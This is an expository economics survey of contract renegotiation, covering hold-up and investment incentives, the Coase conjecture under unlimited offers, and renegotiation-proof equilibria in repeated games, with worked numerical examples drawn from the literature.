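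A principal can more easily change what she sees than who makes the offers. In the example, seeing the agent's effort would be worth 0.54 to her if she expected to renegotiate. Under full commitment, it would be worth only 0.10 if a court could see the effort too. Giving up the right to make offers would be worth 0.44 under Ma's assumption about beliefs, but she would want to make an offer anyway once the agent had done his work.

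## Whether a contract can still protect investment

The contracts in the last section had to give an agent a reason to work. Many contracts also have to give someone a reason to spend money before any trade takes place, often on something that is worth little outside the deal. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, cite Fisher Body, which used special dies to stamp car bodies for General Motors, and power plants next to coal mines. A party may never invest if it expects the other to capture part of the return through hold-up, as the fishermen tried to do in Alaska.

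Suppose a buyer wants a product worth 30 to him. The seller can make it for 20, or she can spend 6 on a machine that cuts her cost to 10. The machine saves her 10, which is more than it costs. Her purchase, like the builder's effort in the last section, is observable but not verifiable, so a contract cannot reward her for it directly.

If they sign nothing in advance and later split the gain from trade equally, she gets 5 without the machine and 10 with it. The machine would raise her share by 5 but cost 6, so she doesn't buy it. A contract with a fixed price of 25 would let her keep the whole saving of 10, and she would buy the machine. But once she has it, she would make a profit at any price above 10, and the buyer may try to renegotiate.

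### When a refusal changes the price

In Hart and Moore's 1988 model, a court can see whether the parties traded and how much the buyer paid. If they did not trade, it cannot tell who refused. Trade therefore requires both parties' consent, and the contract can set only two payments, one for trade and one for no trade. In the examples here, the payment for no trade is zero.

At a price of 25, the buyer might threaten not to buy. The seller can ignore the threat because the buyer gains 5 by buying, so he will take the product when she delivers it. The price stays at 25, and the contract protects her investment.

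The price changes only if one party would refuse to trade at the contract price. Suppose that price is 20 and the seller's cost turns out to be 25. She will not deliver, although the product is still worth 30 to the buyer. Hart and Moore find that the new price will be exactly 25, so the buyer gets the whole gain. He waits until the last day on which letters can arrive and then offers 25. She could send him a contract at 30, but he has no reason to sign it, because he is happy with the old price and she will deliver once she holds his offer. If the buyer were the reluctant party, because the product had become worth only 15 to him and cost 10 to make, the seller would set the price at 15.

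This rule removes the seller's reward for investment when the contract price is too low. Suppose an investment would cut her cost from 28 to 22. At a contract price of 20, she would refuse to deliver whether or not she had invested. The buyer would then raise the price only to her cost, which is 28 without the investment and 22 with it, so he would get the whole saving of 6.

The parties could protect her by setting a price so high that the buyer would always refuse it, say 40. She would always dictate a new price equal to the product's value to him, and would keep everything she saved. But he would gain nothing from investing to make the product more useful to him. Hart and Moore show that a contract can still produce efficient investment if only one party's investment matters or if trade is always worthwhile, but generally not if both need to invest and trade may turn out to be a mistake.

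The price can also depend on messages between the parties. If the messages go by ordinary post, either party can deny receiving them, and the two payments in the contract still determine every later price. If there is a public record of the messages, such as one kept by a telegraph company, the parties can write more elaborate contracts that penalise silence. These contracts can share risk efficiently, but they do not generally solve the problem of investment by both sides.

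### Contracts that give the investor the full return

Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design With Unverifiable Information*, argue that the parties can usually do better if the original contract controls how they renegotiate, by setting suitable default terms and giving one party all the bargaining power. If the buyer has that power, the seller gets only what the default terms would give her, and the buyer gets the rest. He therefore keeps the full return on his investment, and the parties can choose default terms that give the seller the right incentive to invest.

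A penalty for delay can give one party this power. For example, the seller could deposit a large sum that she gets back, without interest, when she and the buyer reach agreement. Each day of bargaining would cost her interest and cost the buyer nothing, so she would give in quickly.

Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, object that this does not deal with parties who abandon the whole contract, including its bargaining rules. The buyer would not give up a helpful penalty for nothing, but he might trade it away in a wider deal, and the seller's expectations about that deal would affect her investment.

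In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) change one assumption in Hart and Moore's model and need no special rules for bargaining. They assume the court can see whether the seller delivered, so the contract can give her the option to deliver at a set price, which the buyer must pay if she does.

Suppose the product has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 30 to the buyer and is otherwise worth 5. The machine saves 10 if they trade, so on average it saves 8. The seller's option price is 18.

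- With the machine, she can make 8 by delivering. If the product is worth 30, she delivers. If it is worth 5, the buyer pays her 8 not to make it.
- Without the machine, she would lose 2 by delivering at 18. If the product is worth 30, the buyer raises the price to 20, which just covers her cost. If it is worth 5, they do not trade. She makes nothing in either case.

The machine is therefore worth 8 to her, the same as it is worth to the two of them together, so she will buy it for 6 but not for 9. If the option price were 25, the machine would be worth 10 to her and she would buy it even for 9, which would be wasteful because it is worth only 8 to them together. Her profit never depends on the product's value to the buyer, so he keeps the full return on anything he does to raise that value.

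Hart and Moore's pessimism about investment by both sides depends heavily on what a court can verify. For ordinary goods, a signed delivery note may be enough evidence.

### Choosing how much to order

Edlin and Reichelstein show that a contract for a fixed quantity can also protect investment, even if the parties share the gain from every later change. Suppose the buyer will need either 50 or 150 units, with equal chance, and the seller can invest to cut its cost by 1 per unit, saving 100 on average. They sign a contract for 100 units, and a court will order them to carry it out if either asks (specific performance). They split any gain from renegotiation equally.

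If the buyer needs 150 units, the seller keeps the whole saving on the 100 units in the contract but only half the saving on the other 50, so she gets 125 of a total saving of 150. Edlin and Reichelstein call the missing 25 a holdup tax.

If he needs only 50 units, she can still insist on making 100, and the investment makes doing so worth 100 more to her. The investment also makes the unwanted units cheaper to produce, so the parties gain 50 less by cancelling them, and her half of that loss is 25. She ends up 75 better off from an investment that saves only 50, and the extra 25 is a breach subsidy.

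She gains 100 on average across the two cases, which is the right reward. Economists studying hold-up had focused on the tax and predicted underinvestment, while those studying legal remedies had focused on the subsidy and predicted overinvestment.

The same order gives the buyer the right reward for raising the value of each unit. This depends on a technical condition, which the example meets because each investment is worth the same per unit in all circumstances.

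Courts more often award expectation damages, which work less well when both parties invest. Under them, the buyer could cut his order from 100 units to 50 and pay the seller the profit she would have made on all 100. She would then gain 100 from her investment, while he would gain only 50 from his. An order for about 83 units would give her the right incentive to invest, but he would need an order for 150.

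At least one party must also be willing to sue, because an order that neither would enforce has no effect on their bargaining. Edlin and Reichelstein suggest setting the price high enough that the seller would always want to enforce the order, with an upfront payment to the buyer to offset the high price.

### When the investment benefits the other party

In these examples, the seller's investment lowers her own costs and the buyer's raises his own value. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call such investments "selfish". They reach very different results for "cooperative" ones, which directly benefit the other party.

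Suppose the product always costs 10 to make, and the seller can spend 6 on a redesign that raises its value to the buyer from 20 to 30. A fixed price of 15 gives her no reason to redesign it, because she earns 5 from the sale either way. With no contract and an equal split, the redesign raises her gain from trade from 5 to 10. This gives her more incentive than the fixed price does, but the extra 5 still does not cover the 6 she would spend.

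An option for the buyer to purchase at 29 would work if the two could not renegotiate, since he would pay that much only for the redesigned product. But he can decline the option and then bargain for half the gain from trade, which brings the price down to 20. Without the redesign he would also decline, and they would agree on 15. So the redesign again earns the seller only 5.

The table compares what she would gain from each investment, before paying the 6 that it costs.

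| Arrangement | Machine that cuts her cost | Redesign that raises his value |
|---|---|---|
| No contract, equal split | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed price, enforced delivery | 10 | 0 |
| Buyer's option at 29, no renegotiation | 10 | 19 |
| Buyer's option at 29, with renegotiation | 5 | 5 |
| No contract, seller dictates the price | 10 | 10 |

Maskin and Moore prove that if the parties care only about average payoffs and split gains equally, no contract can do better for the redesign. A contract could ask both parties whether she has done it and base the price on their answers. But it must also set an outcome for when she says she has and he says she hasn't. The court cannot tell who is lying, so that outcome has to deter both a false claim by her and a false denial by him.

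1. If the contract then requires them to trade at some price, the buyer can always get the redesigned product for that price by denying the redesign. The seller can always get the same price for the ordinary product by claiming to have redesigned it. The redesign therefore cannot raise the price at all.
2. If the contract then forbids trade, they will renegotiate. They will trade at 20 if she has done the redesign and at 15 if she has not, so it can raise the price by at most 5.
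3. A lottery between these outcomes gives a figure between 0 and 5.

As they put it, no contract can return to the seller "more than fifty cents of every dollar" of benefit to the buyer.

The limit is half because the parties split gains equally. A seller with 70 per cent of the bargaining power would gain 7 and do the redesign. Aghion and colleagues would have the contract give her all the bargaining power, which solves the problem if only she needs to invest. Maskin and Moore instead treat bargaining power as fixed by circumstances, such as each side's other opportunities. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a contract can determine who gives way in later talks.

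Many investments benefit both sides. If a seller spent 6 to cut her cost by 4 and raise the buyer's value by 6, she would get back 4 under a fixed price and 5 with no contract. A supplier who tailors a part to one customer's machine may therefore be better off without a fixed price.

The result also assumes that both sides know everything relevant when they bargain. In *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, Vercammen finds that contracts are generally valuable again if the two sides have different information.

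### Products that nobody can describe in advance

Contracts can also fail to protect selfish investment. Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, considers a product that could take many forms, only one of which will turn out to be suitable. The parties cannot say beforehand which one.

Suppose there are 100 possible versions and the machine cuts the cost of the suitable one from 20 to 10. A contract that names one version has a 1 per cent chance of naming the right one. Otherwise the parties have to renegotiate, and the seller keeps only half the saving. On average she gains 5.05 from the machine, hardly more than she would with no contract.

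Letting the buyer choose the version later does not help. He could demand a luxury version that costs 60 to make, then ask for a concession in return for dropping the demand. The machine does not reduce that cost, so it does not strengthen the seller's position, and she again gets half the saving. If the seller chose instead, she could threaten to deliver something cheap and useless. Segal shows that as the number of versions grows, even the best contract becomes little better than no contract.

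*Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* reaches a more hopeful conclusion in a model that covers both Segal's case and cooperative investment. One party has the right to set the terms of trade, and the other has a permanent option to trade on those terms. Because the bargaining has no final round, it can end in more than one way. The parties can therefore expect the outcome to favour the seller if she has invested and the buyer if she has not.

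The contract restores efficient investment without banning renegotiation, but only if both parties hold the right expectations. Its terms also allow outcomes in which investment goes unrewarded.

### Contracts that rely on messages

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that the parties do not have to describe the product in advance. Anyone deciding whether to invest must already have some idea of the possible profits and how likely they are. The contract can therefore specify payoffs, and the parties can fill in the physical details later. For example, it could require a product that is worth 30 to the buyer and costs the seller 10, which the parties would identify once they know which product fits.

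In a survey of the dispute, Tirole (1999) describes a tension between assuming that people are rational enough to foresee their payoffs and assuming that they cannot write adequate contracts. Maskin and Tirole object to the theory's foundations, but they accept that real contracts leave out a great deal.

A court still cannot check what the product is worth, so the contract needs a procedure that gives the parties a reason to report its value truthfully. If they can commit not to renegotiate, the contract can punish a disagreement by forbidding trade. If they cannot, they will trade anyway, and Maskin and Moore's limit applies. They then need a punishment that hurts them both and that they cannot undo.

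Maskin and Moore show how risk can provide one. In the redesign example, the procedure would go as follows.

1. The seller says whether she has done the redesign. If she says no, they trade at 20.
2. If she says yes, the buyer can agree and pay 30, or he can challenge her.
3. If he challenges her, the contract calls for no trade, and he pays her an amount that an instant lottery decides. They then bargain as before and trade at 20 or 15.

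Suppose the lottery payment averages 8 but is so risky that the buyer dislikes it as much as a certain payment of 12, while the seller values it at only 4. If her claim is true, the buyer breaks even by agreeing. If he challenged it, he would gain 10 from the later trade but lose the equivalent of 12, so he agrees. If her claim is false, agreeing would cost him 10 and challenging only 7, so he challenges. Lying would therefore earn her the equivalent of 9, so she tells the truth and earns 10 from the redesign.

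The lottery has to cost the buyer more than 10 and be worth less than 5 to the seller. This is impossible if neither minds risk, because any payment is then worth as much to her as it costs him.

Maskin and Tirole find that even slight risk aversion is enough, and Maskin (2002) repeats the point in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*. But if the parties hardly mind risk, the lottery must be very large. Suppose each party would pay 5 to avoid a coin toss for 100, regardless of their wealth. The buyer would then have to pay about 97 on heads and receive about 81 on tails, although the product is worth at most 30.

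The lottery must also take place immediately, or the parties would agree to cancel it. Maskin and Moore say they disagree with each other about whether this is practical.

A payment to a third party can replace the lottery. If the buyer must pay a third party 12 when he challenges, he faces the same choice as before, and the seller gets nothing from the payment. But she could secretly agree to split the 12 with the third party, and if her share were more than 5, she would gain by making a false claim. Economists disagree about whether a contract can prevent such collusion.

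Maskin has also argued, with Tirole, that fully rational parties should be able to commit not to renegotiate. Oliver Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), which develops a model meant to give a rigorous basis for the idea that contracts are incomplete. Maskin and Tirole's argument does not solve the investment problem for parties who cannot commit not to renegotiate and do not mind risk.

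Procedures like the one above may also stop working if the parties are even slightly unsure of the facts, as Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023) point out in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*. Suppose the buyer thinks the product has not been redesigned but knows that he sometimes misjudges products. If the seller claims to have redesigned it, the buyer may reason that only an honest seller would risk a challenge, and pay 30. A seller who expects this can safely lie.

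### Bargaining that takes time

The limits on these contracts also weaken if renegotiation is slow. In Rubinstein and Wolinsky's example, a seller must spend 1.2 before she learns whether the buyer values her product at 1 or 2, which are equally likely. A price of 1.4 would cover her spending if every buyer had to pay it. If a low-value buyer can refuse, she sells only half the time and earns 0.7 on average. Charging a low-value buyer 0.9 and a high-value buyer 1.7 would bring in 1.3 on average, but a court cannot tell which value a buyer has.

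Rubinstein and Wolinsky show that if the parties can instantly renegotiate any wasteful outcome, the price cannot depend on their values. The result changes if renegotiation takes time and delay makes the sale worth less, because the contract can then punish a party by postponing the sale. The parties cannot avoid this loss by renegotiating if a new agreement would take at least as long to reach as the postponement.

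With this kind of punishment, the contract can use any pricing rule under which the price stays between the seller's value and the buyer's and never falls when either value rises. For the redesign, the contract could set a price of 28 for the better product and 19 for the ordinary one, so the seller would gain 9 from spending 6.

Costly delay alone is not enough. Hart and Moore also consider a product that loses value if the parties trade late, and find that their price rule stays the same because the parties agree on new terms before they lose anything. Rubinstein and Wolinsky's contracts work because the parties cannot reach a new agreement quickly enough. That is more plausible when several lenders must sign than when two managers can change the deal by telephone.

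### Evidence that only one party holds

The parties may be able to prove something about an investment even if they cannot prove its full value. Banerjee and colleagues study hard evidence, such as a document that exists only if certain facts are true. Such evidence need only rule out some possibilities.

Suppose the seller can get an engineer's certificate only if she has done the redesign. The contract can set a price of 28 with the certificate and 19 without it. She will present the certificate if she has it. The parties trade with or without it, so they have nothing to renegotiate.

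If only the buyer received the certificate, he would hide it and pay 19. The contract could fine him for failing to produce it, but then he would also owe the seller the fine when she had not done the redesign, because no certificate would exist. It would be more useful to give him a report that existed only if she had not done the redesign, because he would produce it to get the lower price.

Banerjee and colleagues similarly distinguish between lies that the other party can refute, lies that only the liar could refute, and lies that nobody can refute. They use this distinction to derive the exact condition that the evidence must meet for two parties to have a renegotiation-proof contract. If the parties could not renegotiate, even the certificate that the buyer wants to hide would be enough, because the contract could punish both for contradicting each other.

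## What survives when new offers can always be made

Most of the models so far let the parties renegotiate once, or a fixed number of times. But a last chance to renegotiate is a kind of commitment, because the parties cannot change what they agree then. If only the final contract matters and waiting doesn't reduce payoffs, the principal can wait until the last chance and then offer her full-commitment terms. Strulovici (2016), in *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture*, makes this point and studies what happens when the principal can always make another offer.

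### The Coase conjecture

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist who sells a durable good, and cannot commit to not cutting the price later, would almost immediately charge about what the lowest-value buyer would pay.

Suppose the seller from the rental example sells her machine outright. The buyer is equally likely to be a high type, who values owning it at 30, or a low type, who values it at 10. Under full commitment, she would charge 30 and earn 15 on average. Here, she can name a new price every period until the machine sells, and money loses a tenth of its value with each period of delay.

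As in the rental, a high type expects the price to fall to 10 if he refuses to pay 30. Waiting would gain him 20 next period, which is worth 18 to him now, so he will pay no more than 12 today. The seller charges 12 and then 10, and earns 10.5 on average.

If offers come faster, so that money loses only a hundredth of its value between them, the high type will pay no more than 10.20 and the seller earns 10.05. She gains only a little from having more high types. If they make up 80 per cent of buyers, she starts at about 10.6, cuts the price in several steps and earns about 10.3, compared with 24 under full commitment. The number of steps does not keep growing as offers speed up, so a high type loses almost nothing by waiting for the lowest price.

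The outcome is efficient, because every buyer gets the machine with hardly any delay, but the seller loses nearly all her power over the price.

### When the parties also choose a quantity

Once Coase's seller has sold the machine, there is nothing left to renegotiate. But if a contract also sets a quantity or a quality, the parties can sign it and still both gain from changing it. Strulovici models the negotiation of such contracts.

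1. The principal offers a menu of contracts. The agent picks one or keeps the contract he already has, which at the start may be no contract at all.
2. With a fixed probability η, talks break down and the parties carry out the contract now in force. Another customer might demand an immediate decision, for example.
3. Otherwise, the principal can make a new offer, and the process repeats.

If η is 1, her first offer is also her last, which amounts to full commitment. Strulovici studies what happens as η approaches zero. He interprets this as offers coming faster and faster, so talks do not last longer on average.

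This example uses the values and costs from the example of Battaglini's model, but the buyer's type never changes. A unit is worth 20 to a low type and 30 to a high type, and producing q units costs q²/2, so the efficient quantities are 20 and 30 units. If the types are equally likely, the outcomes are as follows.

| Arrangement | Low type | High type | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 10 units for 200 | 30 units for 800 | 250 |
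| Unlimited offers, η close to 0 | 20 units for 400 | 30 units for 700 | 225 |
| Same terms for everyone | 20 units for 400 | 20 units for 400 | 200 |

The full-commitment contract does not survive. Once a buyer has signed for 10 units, the principal can offer him another 10 for 200. Both types would accept, and she would gain 50 because the extra units cost her 150. A high type who expects this offer can pose as a low type and end up with 20 units for 400, a gain of 200. His own terms in the first row would give him only 100, so he refuses them.

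The principal could try to make a high type give up some of his 200 by holding out and leaving the low type with too few units. But the high type concedes only if he fears that talks will break down while he still has poor terms. If the chance of a breakdown is one in a thousand in each round, a few more rounds hardly worry him. She would have to hold out for hundreds of rounds to get much from him, and over that many rounds a breakdown becomes a serious risk for her too.

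Strulovici proves that as η approaches zero, every equilibrium approaches the outcome in the second row. Each type gets his efficient quantity, and the types separate. Unlike the full-commitment terms, these do not depend on how likely the principal thinks each type is. The principal also keeps a profit that Coase's seller would lose, because the high type wants 10 more units than the low type does, and she can charge him the full value of those units. If no buyer could use more than 20 units, this profit would vanish and both types would get 20 units for 400, as Coase predicted.

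The principal never gives up screening completely. If she holds back one unit from the low type, she loses 0.5 on him and saves 10 on the high type. If she holds back a tenth of a unit, she loses 0.005 and saves 1. However unlikely the high type becomes, holding back some small amount is still worthwhile, so the contract approaches efficiency but doesn't reach it in any round.

The outcome also depends on the contract in force when talks begin. Suppose the buyer already has a contract for 25 units, which is too many for a low type and too few for a high type. The principal can offer to buy back 5 units at 20 each, for the low type, or to sell 5 more at 30 each, for the high type. Neither type wants the other's offer, so she keeps the whole gain of 12.5 with either type. Strulovici shows that she does this in the first round, whatever the value of η.

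### Why economists can often skip the bargaining

Many economists, including Dewatripont and Battaglini, look for contracts that leave no mutually better one available, rather than modeling renegotiation offer by offer. This shortcut was open to doubt because a party with private information might block a deal that would benefit both sides, and models with a single new offer often have inefficient outcomes. Strulovici's result supports the shortcut in his setting, where unlimited offers lead to the same efficient contracts as the shortcut does.

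The principal offers nearly efficient terms at the start, so an observer of real contracts would see little renegotiation even if it were cheap and easy. Strulovici warns against treating this rarity as proof that renegotiation is difficult.

His proof assumes that there are two types of agent, that the principal makes all the offers, and that the principal's payoff depends on the contract but not directly on the agent's type. He expects the result to hold with more types, but it can fail if either of the other two assumptions doesn't hold.

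### When the informed party makes the offers

In *Signalling and Renegotiation in Contractual Relationships*, Poitevin and Beaudry (1993) let the informed party propose contracts and allow infinitely many rounds of renegotiation before the parties carry out the contract. They find that the final contract can still be wasteful.

An entrepreneur may keep more of the risk in his project than he would like, to convince an investor that the project is good. Once she is convinced, both would gain if she took over some of the risk. But if he asks her to, she may conclude that the project is bad, so he does not ask and keeps the extra risk. Gretschko and Wambach explain Poitevin and Beaudry's result this way in *Contract (Re-)Negotiation with Private and Common Values*, and point out that the result requires the informed party to make the offers. If the investor made them, she would learn nothing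 about the project from her own proposal.

Unlimited renegotiation still changes the prediction. In the standard model without renegotiation, good types separate immediately by accepting just enough waste to deter bad types from copying them. Poitevin and Beaudry prove that this never happens with unlimited rounds. Both types may instead sign the same contract first and separate only when they renegotiate, and the terms can then depend on how common each type is. In a later paper, *Contract Renegotiation* (1995), Beaudry and Poitevin again find that the limits set by ex post renegotiation depend on who makes the new offer.

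### When the agent's type affects the principal's payoff

In the quantity example, both types cost the same to supply, but in insurance the customers who value cover most also cost the most, because they make the most claims. Wambach (1999), in *Renegotiation Before Contract Execution*, finds that wasteful contracts can survive in this case even if the uninformed party makes all the offers.

Suppose full cover is worth 12 to a low-risk customer, whose claims cost the insurer 10 on average, and 24 to a high-risk customer, whose claims cost her 20. The two types are equally common, and the insurer sells only full cover. Insuring everyone would be efficient. But at a price of 12 she would gain 2 on each low-risk customer and lose 8 on each high-risk one, so she would make a profit only if fewer than one customer in five were high-risk.

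She therefore first offers cover at 24. If every high-risk customer accepted, she would know that the rest were low-risk and would offer them cover at 12. The high-risk customers would foresee this and wait. In equilibrium, only three quarters of them accept. One in five of the remaining customers is then high-risk, so a price of 12 would earn her nothing and she stops making offers. All the low-risk customers stay uninsured, although cover is worth more to them than it costs her to provide.

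If claims cost 10 for every customer, the insurer would always gain by offering cover at 12 to the remaining customers. Gretschko and Wambach prove that when the principal's payoff does not depend on the agent's type and the number of types is finite, only efficient, separating outcomes are renegotiation-proof. They get the same result when the type that is keener on a larger deal is also worth more to the principal. An example is Michael Spence's model of education, in which education is easier for abler workers and adds more to their output.

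Fudenberg and Tirole's hidden-effort model resembles the insurance case, because the agent who gains most from a safe wage is also the most expensive to insure. Strulovici's result therefore gives no reason to expect unlimited offers to remove the waste in that model.

### What can displace a contract

Part of the disagreement about waste comes from different definitions of "renegotiation-proof". Neeman and Pavlov reject a contract if any better outcome for the parties exists. They would reject the result in the insurance example, because it would be better for the low-risk customers to have cover. Gretschko and Wambach reject a contract only if the parties could also reach the better outcome and stay there. They would accept the result, because the insurer cannot offer cover to the low-risk customers alone and gains nothing by offering it to everyone who is left.

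If there is a last period, a theorist can apply this test by working backwards, as Strulovici does in his paper on persistent information. He rejects a contract only if the parties could replace it with a better one whose later terms would themselves survive. Without a last period, there is nowhere to start. Gretschko and Wambach therefore identify all the renegotiation-proof outcomes together. An outcome here is a contract paired with the principal's belief about the agent, and the whole set must meet two conditions:

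- The principal cannot gain by moving from one outcome in the set to others in the set.
- From any outcome outside the set, the parties can move to outcomes inside it without making the principal or any type of agent worse off.

They show that, under some technical assumptions, any set that meets these conditions matches an equilibrium of a bargaining game with no limit on offers. In *Stable Contracts Under Renegotiation*, Gretschko and Wambach (2023) use the conditions without the game, adapting them from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's concept of stability.

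One of their examples reverses Coase's prediction. A seller has no costs, and buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. She charges 0.5, and the buyers with lower values refuse. She would like to cut the price to 0.25, but if everyone expects any cut to lead to more cuts, down to zero, nobody will pay 0.25. A cut would therefore earn her nothing, so she keeps the price at 0.5, the price she would charge under full commitment.

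This works only because the lowest buyer valuation does not exceed the seller's cost. If every buyer valued the good at 0.1 or more, she could always make a profit by cutting the price to 0.1, and the Coase conjecture would hold again.

Gretschko and Wambach, in *Contract Design with Limited Commitment*, find that waste can also survive when the agent's type can take any value within a range. In their example, a buyer of type θ values quality q at θq, and quality costs the seller q²/2, so the efficient quality for each type is θ. Types are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The seller's best renegotiation-proof contracts sort buyers into groups that get narrower as the type rises. Types from 1 to 1.63 get quality 1 at a price of 1, types from 1.63 to 1.87 get quality 1.63 at a price of 2.03, and so on. Only the lowest type in each group gets the efficient quality.

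The seller earns 0.5 on each buyer in the lowest group. To give each buyer his efficient quality without tempting him to choose another type's terms, she would have to charge type θ a price of (1 + θ²)/2. She would still earn 0.5 on each, so she has no reason to change the contract. If the group contained only types 1 and 1.6, she could sell quality 1.6 to the higher type for 1.96 and earn 0.68 on him, so the group would not survive.

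| Arrangement | Seller's profit |
|---|---|
| She can see the buyer's type | 1.167 |
| Full commitment | 0.667 |
| Best renegotiation-proof contracts | 0.577 |
| Efficient quality for every type | 0.500 |

The seller keeps the wasteful contracts because she is exactly indifferent to replacing them, which is a fragile reason. With a finite number of types, she would gain by replacing them, though perhaps only slightly. If the types in the lowest group ran from 1 to 1.6 in steps of 0.01, she would gain only 0.003 on the highest type, and a small cost of making a new offer would stop her. Gretschko and Wambach do not say which assumption about types is more realistic. They compare the groups to pay grades, in which an employer pays different workers the same, though employers may have other reasons for using grades.

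### A contract that hides information from the seller

Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023), in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, return to the seller of a durable good and let her offer long-term contracts that she can cancel in any period without the buyer's consent. Although this gives her less commitment than a renegotiable contract would, they prove that she still earns more than the low-type buyer's value, and that the difference does not shrink to zero as offers become more frequent.

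Brzustowski and colleagues were inspired by smart contracts, computer programs that carry out a deal automatically. The issuer can often switch such a program off. The researchers report that 12 of the 15 most popular protocols in decentralised finance had keys that allowed this. A program can also store information that the seller cannot read, and she loses the use of that information if she switches the program off.

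Suppose again that the machine is worth 30 or 10, with equal chance. A contract of the kind they describe could work as follows.

1. The buyer tells the program his value, and the seller does not see his answer.
2. If he reports 30, the program sells him the machine at 11.25 with probability 0.8. If he reports 10, it does not sell to him in the first period.
3. In every later period, the program sells with the same small probability whatever he reported, at a price equal to the value he reported. The probability is set so that waiting reduces the value of a later sale by a quarter on average.

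A high type who tells the truth gains 18.75 with probability 0.8, or 15 on average. He gains nothing from a later sale, because he would pay 30, the machine's full value to him. If he lies, he eventually gets the machine for 10, but the gain of 20 is worth only 15 after the delay, so he has no reason to lie.

If the machine is unsold after the first period, the seller puts the chance of a high type at one in six. She learns nothing more while it remains unsold, because the program is equally likely to sell to either type. If she dropped the contract, no new one would earn her more than selling at 10. If she keeps it, the program will charge each type the right price, 13.33 on average. Even after the delay, this is worth slightly more than 10 to her, so she keeps the contract.

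Her profit is 10.5 on average, however quickly she could replace the contract. If money loses a tenth of its value with each period of delay, the program sells with probability one third in each later period. If it loses a hundredth, the probability falls to about 3 per cent, and the overall loss from waiting stays the same. If 80 per cent of buyers were high types, a contract of the same kind would earn her 14.4, compared with about 10 under the Coase conjecture. Brzustowski and colleagues do not claim that such a contract is her best, so she may be able to earn more.

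The seller gains less than the buyer loses. When the buyer types are equally common, her profit is 0.5 above Coase's prediction of 10, while the buyer's average gain falls from 10 to 7.5 because of the higher prices and the delay.

Laura Doval and Vasiliki Skreta reach the opposite conclusion for contracts that last one period. Their contracts can also collect the buyer's report in private and reveal only a signal based on it. But each contract ends with the period, so the seller loses no hidden information by writing a new one. As Brzustowski and colleagues explain, Doval and Skreta prove that the seller can then do no better than name a price in each period, and the Coase conjecture holds.

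## Agreements that no court enforces: whether punishment survives an offer to start again

The contracts in earlier sections had default terms that either party could ask a court to enforce. Some agreements have no such backing. For example, *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1995) models loans between sovereign parties in which a borrower repays only because its lenders would otherwise change future payments.

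An agreement that no court enforces depends on the threat that a breach will spoil later dealings. But spoiling them usually hurts both sides, so after a breach, both may prefer to overlook it.

### Why forgiveness undermines the threat

Suppose two traders exchange goods every month. Each can cooperate by sending good merchandise or defect by sending junk. The table shows what a trader earns in a month, using payoffs from *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989).

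| | Other trader cooperates | Other trader defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

A trader earns 1 more this month by defecting, whatever the other trader does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if the traders met only once, both would defect.

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next month. If δ is one half, cooperating for ever is worth 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 to each trader. Suppose they agree that if either cheats, both will defect from then on. A cheater gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, which is less than 4, so neither cheats. The threat deters cheating whenever 3 is no more than 2/(1 − δ), which is true when δ is at least one third.

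Neither trader can gain by abandoning this agreement alone, even after a breach, because sending good merchandise to someone who sends junk only loses money. Game theorists call such an agreement a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But after a breach, both gain by abandoning it together, because the future is worth 0 to each under the agreement and 4 if they start again. If they expect to start again, a cheater gets 3 now and 4 from next month, worth 5 in all, and the threat no longer deters anyone.

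Farrell and Maskin find the usual reasoning inconsistent. It explains cooperation by the threat of permanent defection, but people who believe they can sustain cooperation will not give it up forever just because one of them cheated once.

### Weak renegotiation-proofness

Farrell and Maskin therefore compare the futures that a single agreement prescribes. A self-enforcing agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if no future it prescribes, after any history, is worse for everyone than another future it prescribes. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the same definition and called it internal consistency.

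Permanent defection does not survive an offer to start again, since both traders prefer the 4 they each get from cooperating to the 0 they get from defecting. A penance does survive. For example, after a breach the offender might have to cooperate for one month while the victim defects, before both go back to cooperating. If the offender refuses, the penance starts again the next month.

1. The victim earns 3 during the penance and 2 a month afterwards. Forgiving the offender at once would give her only 2 a month throughout, so she insists on the penance.
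2. The offender loses 1 during the penance and then has cooperation to look forward to. His future is worth −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ). If he refuses, he gets 0 this month and faces the same choice next month, so he complies as long as that sum is not negative. This requires a discount factor of at least one third.
3. Cheating in the first place gains him 1 and costs him 3 the following month, because he gets −1 instead of 2. It does not pay if 3δ is at least 1, which is again a discount factor of at least one third.

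With a discount factor of one half, a breach leaves the offender with a future worth 1 and the victim with one worth 5. Ordinary cooperation is worth 4 to each, so the offender would gain from returning to it and the victim would lose.

The penance requires no more patience than permanent defection does. Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that renegotiation never makes cooperation harder to sustain in this game. Farrell and Maskin call this result unusual. It holds because the victim can keep the offender's payoff down to what he could get by defecting for ever, while doing very well herself.

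### When punishing costs the victim too much

In other games the victim may have to choose between hurting the offender and protecting her own payoff. Farrell and Maskin show that an agreement can be weakly renegotiation-proof only if there is a punishment for each party that meets two requirements. The victim must earn at least as much while punishing as she does under the agreement, and the offender must earn no more than he does under the agreement, even if he cheats on the punishment. They also argued that a slightly stricter version of these requirements is sufficient if the parties are patient. Thirty years later, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in the proof of sufficiency and fixed it by tightening the conditions slightly.

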